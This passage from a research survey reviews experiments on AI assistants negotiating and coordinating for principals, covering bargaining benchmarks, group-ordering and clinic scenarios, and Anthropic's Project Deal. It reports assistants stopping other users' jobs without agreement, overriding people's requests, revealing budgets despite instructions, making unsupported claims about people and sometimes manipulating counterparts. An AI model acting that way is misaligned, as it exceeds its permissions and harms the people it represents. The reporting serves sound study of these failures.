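A weak assistant was therefore much more expensive for sellers than for buyers. The wider set of sales shows the same pattern. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer and the seller's model changed. A farm that sells through a cheap assistant may have more to lose than a shopper who buys through one. The dollar averages are only a rough guide, because the average payment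 was over $1.4 million and a few expensive homes probably dominate them. The effect on the price of a phone could be quite different.

These models are no longer current, and GPT-3.5 belongs to the family behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. In *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues used cases from a business school's negotiation course and found that a newer model, GPT-5, did at least as well as trained students. That result doesn't show whether the gap between strong and weak assistants has narrowed. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to fix on one end of the range of possible agreements, regardless of their bargaining power.

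In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They sorted the models into three tiers of capability. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determined the joint gain, and the payment divided it. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was, so it had a reason to understate demand.

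The weaker assistant got less even when both models came from the same company. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the joint gain, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. In pairings of stronger and weaker models from the same company, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by roughly 17 percentage points.

Between companies, a model's capability was a poor predictor of its share of the gain. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the top models of the other two companies, while Google's top Gemini model kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A principal who pays for a very capable assistant could still lose out if it concedes too much when selling.

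Two copies of the same model don't always split the gain evenly. Buyers got 70% on average when both sides used a Qwen model, 50% with Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models. *The Automated but Risky Game* treats a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the fair baseline, but two copies of a model can favour one role, so this kind of baseline can hide a smaller party's loss. For example, a seller who got 30% against an identical assistant would show no loss.

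### Agreements worse than no deal

A weaker assistant can also accept a deal that its principal should have refused. In the consumer sales, Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.3% and 5.8%. The other models did better, but stronger negotiators didn't always keep to the limits more reliably. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet it went over budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

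A sale below cost leaves the seller worse off than its fallback. Going over budget doesn't always leave the buyer worse off, as in Stanford HAI's example of the $900 iPhone, but overspending can still be a serious problem for someone who doesn't have the money.

Assistants exceeded the buyer's budget only when it was below the retail price, so the overspending affected the buyers with the least to spend. This is partly a result of the design, which set the lowest budget below the seller's cost. No deal could respect both limits at that budget, so the assistants should have walked away. Some weaker models instead kept asking for a discount long after the seller had named its final price.

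Some assistants for buyers with generous budgets revealed the budget when the seller's assistant asked, despite instructions not to, and then paid more than the retail price. The newer OpenAI models and the DeepSeek models didn't overpay like this. But across all the models, the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest, because assistants often accepted the first price within the limit. A buyer could give the assistant a cap below the true one, but would risk missing some worthwhile deals.

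Liang and Xu's results suggest that better models have largely solved the problem of loss-making deals, at least when the calculation is clear. The least capable tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. The assistants had the exact profit formulas in their prompts, so the failures were mistakes in using information they already had.

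The least capable tier nevertheless achieved 91% of the largest possible joint gain. A contract can set nearly the right quantity but a payment so high that the buyer loses money. The seller gains whatever the buyer overpays, so the total doesn't change, and anyone who judges assistants by joint gain alone would miss the buyer's loss.

Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps that companies use with such systems. They recommend automatically checking each side's profit before a weak model can sign. This check takes few resources and would have caught every loss-making contract in their simulation, but like a spending cap, it works only if the principal knows its own costs and fallback.

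*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether an assistant walks away when it should. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, put each of 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations against a fixed program rather than another language model. The program had a private limit price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The researchers knew all three, but the tested assistant had to infer them.

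In some of these negotiations, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest. Because the program never accepted a price beyond its own limit, any agreement would leave the tested assistant's principal worse off than no deal. TERMS-Bench counts these false agreements separately from successful deals and uses another measure for invalid actions and breaches of the principal's limit. The leading models almost always reached a deal when a worthwhile one existed, but they differed in how well they followed the rules, how accurately they judged the counterpart and how much of the gain they obtained.

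### Reaching a deal and getting a good one

A high deal rate can hide a poor result. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept $60, so the joint gain is $40. At $90, the buyer gets a quarter of it. An assistant that always bought at $90 would have a perfect deal rate. TERMS-Bench therefore separates two parts of an assistant's performance in negotiations where a worthwhile deal exists:

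average share of the joint gain = proportion of negotiations that end in a deal × average share when there is a deal

The two parts can conflict, as a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating assistants. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted their assistants to a negotiation they had not been told about, over a used table, which tested whether the prompts worked beyond the lamp. In the final round, every assistant negotiated with every other twice in each of three settings: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, while the two contracts had several issues that the parties could trade against one another.

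The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, and a later version of the study counted 182,812. The organisers scored each assistant on the value it claimed for itself, the value it created jointly with its counterpart, the impression it left on the counterpart and the number of turns it took. They also had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. For each outcome they estimated

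outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

where β₁ measures how the outcome changes with warmth when dominance stays the same, and β₂ does the reverse.

Across all negotiations, warmer assistants claimed and created more value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant assistants claimed more value in the chair sale. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm assistants earned fewer points than cold ones in the two contract settings, warmth no longer had a clear effect on the value created, and dominant assistants got better terms.

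Warmth therefore helped mainly by preventing failed talks. The results don't show that warm assistants were better at finding swaps. Suppose a warm assistant reaches a deal 90% of the time and gains $50 when it does, while a dominant one reaches a deal 70% of the time and gains $60. The warm assistant averages $45 per negotiation and the dominant one $42, but the dominant one looks better if only signed contracts are compared.

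A party with a poor fallback has a good reason to use a warm assistant and accept somewhat worse terms, but the other side doesn't have the same reason to be warm in return. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly. A large chain could then use a dominant assistant against a small farm without much risk of losing the deal.

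These are associations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways. The satisfaction scores came from AI models, although they correlated fairly well with human ratings (r = 0.58). A satisfied counterpart may have got a bad deal without realising it. Still, the competition is good evidence that the result depends on a principal's instructions as well as the choice of model. The overall winner's prompt made its assistant work through goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before each offer. Some assistants did well by manipulating their counterparts.

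### Delay and instructed patience

Assistants can also lose part of the gain by taking too long. Liang and Xu's assistants agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain before counting delay. The researchers compared the assistants' speed with that of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best move it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers arrive. The assistants took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for two negotiators who played this way.

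In the model, as in Rubinstein's, the gain shrinks with every round. The extra rounds destroyed 21% to 34% of the largest possible joint gain. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test. Two assistants can exchange several offers in a minute, so the real loss would usually be much smaller. More capable AI models took more rounds than less capable ones (3.25 compared with 2.75), but found better contracts by doing so.

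Patience had by far the largest effect on how the assistants divided the gain. The prompts told both assistants how much each side would lose by waiting, and these amounts explained 90% of the variation in the division. The model's capability, the buyer's level of demand and the right to make the first offer together explained the other 10%.

A principal can choose what the prompt says about patience. The farm that needs cash on Friday could tell its assistant to negotiate as if it could wait for months. Liang and Xu found that choosing this setting well raised a principal's payoff, although the best choice depended on the role and the model. This result may not hold for the farm, because each assistant in the simulation knew the other's stated patience and had no reason to doubt it. A real supermarket chain might not believe the farm, and it could give its own assistant the same instruction.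 If both then held out, the delay would hurt the farm more than the chain.

Limiting the assistants to numerical offers also changed how they split the gain. When GPT-5-mini bought from another copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's two more capable models, the restriction favoured sellers. A platform that makes every assistant use a standard form could therefore favour one side, even if its operator didn't intend it.

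### Building rules into the protocol

Companies have begun to connect assistants through shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent, which sets out how AI agents find one another and exchange messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* points out that these protocols don't cover whether the resulting agreement is efficient or fair. The study tests whether extra rules could help. One version fixes the order of turns and the kinds of message assistants may send. Another adds a program that checks each message against the rules and, if necessary, repairs it before the other side receives it.

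The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. In free conversation, one model reached agreement in 29 negotiations and the other in 28. With fixed rules, both reached agreement in all 30, an improvement small enough that it could easily be chance. An earlier analysis had suggested a much larger improvement, but the software had misread some of the conversations. With both models, the checking program also made the outcomes more consistent. That would make a deal more predictable for a smaller party, though the terms could still be bad.

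A second experiment tested an auction in which honesty is the best strategy. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. Bidding $97 wouldn't lower the price it pays if it wins, because that price depends on someone else's bid. But if a rival bids $98, the bidder loses an item it could have bought for $2 less than its value. Bidding above $100 only adds the risk of paying more than the item is worth.

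In 30 auctions per model, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only 3.3% of the time, though its bids were usually close to the true value. These deviations didn't change who won, but they show that an assistant may not bid honestly even when the rule makes honesty its best strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions for bargaining depend on assistants responding sensibly to their incentives, as does any promise a platform makes based on such a rule.

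### Training a system towards Nash's rule

Another approach is to build the division rule into a model. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a system that proposes divisions close to Nash's rule while keeping both parties above their fallbacks. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Instead of an image, this system produces two numbers, one for each party's utility:

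1. It receives each party's fallback, budget and priorities.
2. It starts with two random numbers.
3. A neural network trained on examples of divisions moves them towards a plausible result in 10 to 15 steps.
4. During roughly the last third of the process, a correction also moves them towards a lower value of a penalty L.

In the notation used for Nash's rule, and without a small constant that prevents numerical errors, the penalty is

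L = −α Σ log g(xᵢ − sᵢ) + β Σ g(sᵢ − xᵢ + m) + γ g(x₁² + x₂² − 1)

The function g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth substitute for "z if positive, otherwise zero". The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part matters. The first part adds the logarithms of the gains, which rewards a larger product of the gains, as Nash's rule does. The second part penalises a result that gives either party less than its fallback plus a small margin m. The third discourages results outside a quarter circle, which the method uses as the limit of what is feasible.

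Singh and colleagues tested the system on 25,000 artificial negotiations and on two collections of negotiations between people. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and in Deal or No Deal they divided books, hats and balls. Nash efficiency in the table is the product of the gains as a percentage of the largest possible product.

| Data | Both above fallback, without correction | Both above fallback, with correction | Nash efficiency, without correction | Nash efficiency, with correction |
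| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | 93.9% | 100% | 24.3% | 99.5% |
| CaSiNo | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 88.7% |

The timing of the correction mattered. Applying it at every step reduced Nash efficiency on the artificial data to 59.3%, and moving the finished result to the frontier in one step gave only 50.6%. Singh and colleagues argue that models trained only to imitate people also copy the human habit of settling for too little, and that the correction can overcome this.

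The 100% scores are weaker evidence of protection for smaller parties than they appear. In both human datasets, the system kept everyone above their fallback even without the correction, so the correction improved results only in the artificial negotiations. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same data on which they reported results, which tends to make a system look better than it would on new negotiations.

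Nash efficiency can be high even when one party does badly, and the score alone doesn't show who bears the shortfall. For the supermarket chain and the farm, Nash's rule gives (60, 20), with a product of 1,200. The even split (50, 15) has a Nash efficiency of 62.5%, which is higher than the system's score on CaSiNo. The division (70, 15), where the chain bluffed and kept the whole improvement, scores 87.5%, about the same as the system's result on Deal or No Deal.

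The system also doesn't negotiate. It handles only two parties and needs to know both sides' fallbacks and priorities in advance, which real parties have reasons to hide or misstate. Even if both sides report honestly, it outputs a pair of utilities, and someone would still have to find a contract that produces them. It could help a trusted mediator with good information, but not a farm's assistant that had to get this information from the chain.

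### Payoffs chosen by the researcher

In all of these simulations, researchers decided what the parties wanted. The buyer of a simulated car wants a low price within a stated budget. Liang and Xu's buyer wants profit, and its assistant has the formula for calculating it. TERMS-Bench gives the assistant an exact limit price and sets the value of no deal at zero. None of the two-party scores includes harm to anyone outside the deal.

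In a simulated negotiation, the researcher uses the same payoffs to instruct the assistant and to score the result, so the assistant can't lose points by misunderstanding its principal. An assistant representing a real person could often misunderstand what that person wants and get a worse result, as the 61% accuracy in Anthropic's Project Swap suggests.

Suppose the farm's assistant reverses the farmer's priorities, valuing the delivery schedule at 20 points and the payment date at 10. The chain offers to let the farm choose the payment date if the chain can set the schedule. The assistant values this swap at 10 points and an even split on each issue at 15, so it insists on the even split. By the values in its instructions, the farm gains 5 points, but the farmer actually loses 5 because the swap was really worth 20.

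## Simulated groups of assistants

In a group, a principal can lose out even if nobody negotiates badly. The assistants may each wait for another to act, or one may finalise the arrangement before reading everyone's requests. Paliskara and colleagues, who count displaced patients in their simulated clinic, measured the losses from such failures. They ran the same group tasks with either one shared assistant acting for all the users or a separate assistant for each user that could message the others.

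### One assistant for everyone, or one each

In all 77 scenarios, the users shared something that couldn't satisfy all of them:

- In 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers ran overnight jobs on one budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process.
- In 3 scenarios, four programmers each wanted a change added to shared software before a deadline, but the test machines couldn't check all four changes in time.
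- In 24 scenarios, urgent patients competed with routine ones for appointments at the fully booked clinic.
- In 25 scenarios, 4, 8 or 16 people placed a joint food order or made a joint booking, and one of them had a specific request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less.

All the scenarios except the software ones form a benchmark called MAMUBench. The researchers tested up to five models in each setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. The table gives the results for the two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible plan's value. The clinic rows show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The last row shows how often the final order or booking matched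 the specific request.

| Setting | Opus 5, shared | Opus 5, separate | Sonnet 5, shared | Sonnet 5, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group order or booking | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

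The shared assistant did better in every row, but the size of its advantage varied greatly. In the clinic, much depended on whether one assistant heard all the facts about a patient. A man on warfarin, a blood thinner, might call only to move a routine test, and his daughter might mention in a later call that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. Together, these facts make him an urgent patient. With GPT-5.6-sol, separate assistants were 4 percentage points behind the shared one when each patient gave all the facts in one call, and nearly 36 points behind when the facts were spread across calls.

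The clinic comparison may somewhat exaggerate the loss because, during development, the researchers screened the scenarios so that a shared assistant running on Sonnet 5 could succeed 80% of the time. They did no similar screening for separate assistants.

One of the budget scenarios shows what the users stood to gain. Four researchers wanted a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Nadia needed 72 million for tests that would decide a product launch on Monday. Viktor wanted 54 million for a paper, Omar wanted 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa wanted 90 million for an experiment that could wait until Friday. All the jobs started automatically. If nobody stepped in, they would use up the budget in a little over five hours, before any had finished, so everyone's fallback was close to nothing.

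The budget could instead cover all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's. Nobody would end up below their fallback, but Omar and Rosa would gain nothing. As in two-party bargaining, making sure nobody loses is much easier than deciding who gets the gain.

Conflicting interests may not explain the whole loss. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. In CooperBench, the benchmark behind this finding, pairs succeeded in 25% of cases, about half as often as a single agent doing both parts. But Anthropic found that groups of agents with a common goal, in a simulated consultancy and software team, produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent.

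### Inaction, overriding and unread messages

A smaller share of assistants acted when the team sharing a token budget was larger. With Sonnet 5, 66% of assistants acted at least once in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. Size could matter because an assistant that cuts its own principal's jobs achieves little unless others do the same, and nobody was responsible for deciding whose jobs to cut.

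Some assistants solved this problem by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement. The system let any assistant stop any job, and recorded who had done it. The GPT and Qwen assistants averaged between 3.9 and 7.1 of these unagreed cuts per run, Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 made none. Runs with such cuts usually achieved a higher total than other runs of the same scenario, so a platform that chose its assistants by group total would tend to pick ones that take from other users.

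Assistants also often overrode requests in group orders. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius, who has coeliac disease, wants two gluten-free side dishes so that the others can have proper meals, and an order that respects this costs $91.90. If another assistant swaps his side dishes for a full gluten-free meal, the order no longer fits the budget unless a colleague gets less. Across all the group scenarios, an assistant made at least one change that went against the request and left the requester worse off in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Opus 5's assistants restored the request before placing the order in 45% of the cases where they had overridden it.

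The person's own assistant had usually passed the request on. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the assistant that placed the order had been sent the request or represented the person who made it. But a message could still be waiting when the assistant placed the order, and the request was in the text its model had received in only 47% to 67% of completed runs. The order met the request in 56% to 68% of the runs where the model had received it, and in 19% to 36% of the runs where it hadn't.

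In 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5, assistants also made claims about people that their information did not support. Opus 5 judged the claims in both sets of runs, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. They also did not establish that the false claims or the overrides caused the poor results. Even so, if an assistant falsely claims that a colleague doesn't mind going without, that colleague could miss a meal.

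More messages wouldn't necessarily help. In the clinic, teams that couldn't message each other did at least as well as teams that could, for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messaging and 69.5% with it. The assistants still shared the calendar and patients' notes, which contained much of the information they needed. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed a patient whose facts were spread over several calls, at least one assistant had all the facts by the end of the run. The assistants often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

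### Remedies for one setting that failed in another

The researchers added a team leader, an extra assistant with no principal of its own, to teams of Claude models. In the budget scenarios, every version of this change improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When they also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight users did better than the shared assistant.

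The leader and the shared assistant had different instructions, so this result doesn't show that a leader with a team is better than a shared assistant. The researchers told the leader to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares. In the ranking instruction, they also described a zero allocation as "a normal, defensible outcome". They told the shared assistant to do its best for everyone. Part of the leader's success may therefore have come from permission to leave some people with nothing.

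In the hardest software scenario, the four changes needed 130 minutes of testing, but only 105 were available. Separate assistants achieved 65% of the best plan with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5, and adding a leader without guidance cut this to 38% and 44%. The results rose to 95% and 96% when the leader and all the assistants knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader immediately dropped the last item. Opus 5's assistants did just as well without a leader once they knew the order. These versions ran only five times per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain. The remedy worked because the release manager had already decided whose work mattered least, so the assistants didn't have to settle it among themselves.

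In group orders, letting only a leader place the order was about as effective as running the same scenario again. When the researchers repeated the Opus 5 runs that had originally failed, the assistants honoured the request in 45.5% of them, compared with 47.4% with a leader. It worked much better to have the ordering system reject an order while the assistant placing it had unread messages, which raised the figure to 73.1%. With Sonnet 5, this check raised it from 30.3% to 62.3%.

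The researchers then added notes on each person's part of the order and required each assistant to approve its own principal's part. The figures were now 78.9% for Opus 5 and 72% for Sonnet 5, although the improvement over the simpler check could be due to chance. Approval gives a user with a weak assistant some protection against being overruled, but it also gives every assistant a veto, so one that doesn't respond can hold up the whole order. The recovery figures don't reflect this problem because they leave out repeated runs that never produced an order.

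Written rules were less effective than rules enforced by the system. The researchers told the assistants not to change other people's items without agreement and not to order until everyone had something. With these rules, Opus 5's success rate rose from 44% to 58% and Sonnet 5's from 37% to 61%, still below the shared assistant's 88% and 75%. The assistants still made more than 90% of their overriding changes to other people's items before those people's assistants had sent any message. The rules reduced the share of completed orders that left at least one person with nothing from 13% to 7% for Opus 5 and from 28% to 17% for Sonnet 5.

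The researchers wrote different instructions for the clinic, too. They told the assistants not to put urgent patients off with alternatives such as a waiting list, to act on what relatives told them, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both teams then did better than the shared assistant, which had not received these instructions. Separate assistants can therefore coordinate well when someone has worked out in advance how they are likely to fail, but groups that form on the spot won't usually have that help.

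### Recognising a saboteur without reaching a deal

In all these scenarios, the users wanted the group to succeed. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Five organisations negotiated a project with five issues and four options for each, which made 4⁵ = 1,024 possible agreements. In the main version, each of the four honest parties valued an agreement at up to 100 points and had a fallback worth between 60 and 70. Only 8 to 10 of the 1,024 agreements met all four fallbacks. The fifth party posed as an aviation safety body with ordinary demands.

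The parties took turns proposing a complete agreement, and the others voted on it. A proposal needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own. If none passed within 15 rounds, everyone got their fallback. One no vote could not block a deal, but once the saboteur voted no, all four honest parties had to accept, so each of them had a veto. Some of the honest assistants had instructions to hold out for more than their fallback, which made a veto more likely.

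The same parties played 20 different games. After each one, the assistants rated how far they trusted the others, using either a formula based on counts of good and bad behaviour, a fixed checklist, or their own criteria. They carried these ratings into the next game. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game in the main version, the honest assistants gave the saboteur their lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of assessments.

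Yet the ratings alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements for either model. Between 47% and 64.5% of games still ended without a deal, although a deal that met every honest party's fallback always existed. The assistants also needed instructions on how to use the ratings when proposing and voting. In a version with one hard bargainer instead of two, Grok reached agreement in 45.5% of games without ratings and in up to 68.5% with both ratings and instructions.

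The researchers tested whether better ratings or better use of them caused the improvement by giving the instructed assistants the same ratings that uninstructed ones had formed. With the formula-based ratings, Grok's agreement rate rose from 35.5% to 66%. The researchers call the agreements lost by using ratings poorly the "trust–agreement gap". In the version with two hard bargainers, Grok's improvement in this test was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini was usually better at spotting the saboteur but showed no clear benefit from the instructions.

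Many talks failed by one vote because a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a deal that was better than the hard bargainer's fallback. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main version when it had ratings, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

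A principal with a poor fallback loses the most from such a failure, and the party that holds out may have much less to lose. Sarker and colleagues report the honest parties' average gain, which can rise even if the worst-off party gains nothing. Under the voting rule, a deal that the saboteur opposes needs every honest party's vote, which gives the worst-off party some protection. But this protects a party only if its assistant rejects deals below its fallback. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in 99.5% of games, and in about two thirds of those agreements a party accepted less than its fallback.

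Results from other models suggest that these games aren't inherently too hard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did reason step by step, reached agreement in 94.5% of games without any trust ratings and almost never accepted less than its fallback.

The games build on six-party negotiations that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2023, which also included greedy and hostile parties. There, one party chose the final deal after a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers then checked it against everyone's private minimum. The newer games add voting and repeated play, so researchers can see which party blocks an agreement and whether the others learn from it.

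### Who gets left out of a coalition

Theory predicts that some parties will form a coalition without the rest if they can gain by it. Few experiments have had language models negotiate both who joins and how to share the gain, so there is little evidence on whom the models would leave out or how close their divisions would come to the core or the Shapley value.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies which groups agents form to answer questions under a fixed rule that splits each group's value equally among its members. The researchers check whether any single agent would prefer to move to another group or work alone.

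This check can miss a kind of exclusion that matters to small parties. In the buying group where the hotel and café B could save $90 without café C, equal shares would pass the check because neither would want to leave alone, even though both would gain by leaving together. The core takes such joint departures into account.

Other work uses the Shapley value to set the shares instead of testing whether assistants would arrive at those shares themselves. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) redistributes rewards among self-interested language-model agents according to their contributions, and notes that these are difficult to measure directly. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates Shapley values in a simulation with artificial agents, and leaves tests with real language models to a later study.

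*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) measures harm more directly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 represents three groups that choose among eight plans, by majority vote in one version and unanimously in the other. In 12 of the 18 games, the groups' interests conflict and only one plan benefits all three. One representative makes an opening offer, the other two make counteroffers, and the first then puts a final offer to a vote. The study records a "harmful exclusion" whenever the adopted plan gives any group less than its fallback.

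Under majority rule, two representatives can impose such a plan on the third. Under unanimity, it can pass only if a group's representative votes against that group's interests. The study counts votes as cast, including mistaken ones, so it can detect this failure too. All three representatives use the same model, so the experiment does not test what happens when one group has a weaker assistant.

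### What a shared assistant costs each user

In these experiments, having a separate assistant didn't give users better representation. In the group orders, the shared assistant honoured the one user's specific request about twice as often as a team that included that user's own assistant. The shared assistant could see all the requests together and didn't have to wait for messages.

However, nobody else represents a user whom the shared assistant leaves out. In the token-budget case, Rosa had said she could wait, so dropping her jobs was reasonable. A user who described urgent work in modest terms could have their jobs dropped too. The researchers based each job's value on the priority that the user's message conveyed, and a shared assistant has to infer priorities from the same kind of message. As with any rule that maximises a sum, this would give real users a reason to exaggerate.

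The shared assistants in this study also had no reason to favour anyone. But if a supermarket chain ran one assistant for itself and all its suppliers, the assistant might coordinate deliveries very well and still give most of the gain to the chain, and the farm would have no assistant of its own to refuse the terms. The experiments don't show how well a shared assistant would resist pressure from the user who pays for it.

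Parties that share an assistant also share information with it. For the dinner order, the shared assistant could read notes on everyone's health and food preferences, while each separate assistant had only its own principal's notes. In a commercial negotiation, a shared assistant might know every party's fallback, which would help it apply Nash's rule, but a single leak could leave the weaker party with a much smaller share. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that models reveal substantially more private information in conversations with several people than one-to-one tests suggest. Smaller models that users can run on their own computers were even more vulnerable than leading ones, and existing defences gave only partial protection.

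Developers have mostly designed large language models to serve one dominant user, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In their tests of assistants with several users, no model scored above 64.8% on arranging meetings. One model scored 99.6% for privacy but only 60.1% for usefulness, so keeping secrets can make a shared assistant much less helpful.

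It remains unclear whether a shared assistant is better for the worst-off user, because Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured other outcomes. In the budget and software scenarios, their main score was the group's total. In the group orders, it was whether one particular user's request survived, which is little evidence of how the other users fared. The clinic score did count whether displaced patients got another appointment, but not how long they had to wait for it.

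For budget scenarios with four users, the researchers also calculated the Jain index, which measures how evenly the users' results are spread:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² / [4 × (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²)]

Here xᵢ is user i's result. The index is 1 if all four users do equally well and 0.25 if only one achieves anything. Opus 5 spread its results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. But the index can be high even when everyone does badly. It is 1 if all four users complete 10% of their work, and about 0.91 if three complete everything and the fourth completes 40%, even though the worst-off user completes four times as much as in the first case.

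*μ-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter test to voice assistants that several people share. It counts a conversation as a success only if the assistant meets every goal and constraint, so good results for some can't make up for failing another user. The open-weight speech models, which anyone can download, all scored below 20%.

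## Experiments in which assistants represented real people

In December 2025, Anthropic gave each of 69 employees at its San Francisco office an assistant, and the assistants traded the employees' belongings for a week. Unlike the principals in a simulation, these employees had to explain what they wanted in their own words, and some took home traded items such as a snowboard or a bag of ping-pong balls.

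Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their assistant to behave. The answers became the assistant's instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adding what the assistant had earned and subtracting what it had spent. The market ran on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. Software picked assistants at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Participants couldn't intervene or approve anything, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

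The company ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every assistant used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its assistants made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and people exchanged the goods. Participants answered a survey about all four markets before learning which was real and how they differed.

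Nobody in Project Deal lost money through a weaker assistant, because Haiku negotiated only in markets whose deals weren't carried out. But the belongings and the participants' wishes were real, and each person's instructions came from the same interview in all four markets.

### What the weaker model cost

The two mixed markets made it possible to compare people with themselves. Someone who had Opus in one and Haiku in the other offered the same things and had given the same instructions, so any difference in their results came from the models, the other traders or luck. For prices, Anthropic made a similar comparison between sales of the same item:

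price = item effect + market effect + βₛ × (1 if the seller has Opus) + βᵦ × (1 if the buyer has Opus) + error

The item effect accounts for price differences between items, such as a snowboard and ping-pong balls. βₛ is the extra money a seller gets when represented by Opus, and βᵦ is the change in what a buyer pays when represented by Opus. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference.

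| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received by a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid by a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price across all four markets was $20.05, so a seller with Haiku gave up about 13% of that and a buyer with Haiku overpaid by about 12%. The two sides lost about the same, whereas in the simulated retail sales a weak assistant had cost sellers much more than buyers.

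Some of the loss came from the asking price, before any haggling. An Opus assistant listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku assistant listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 difference.
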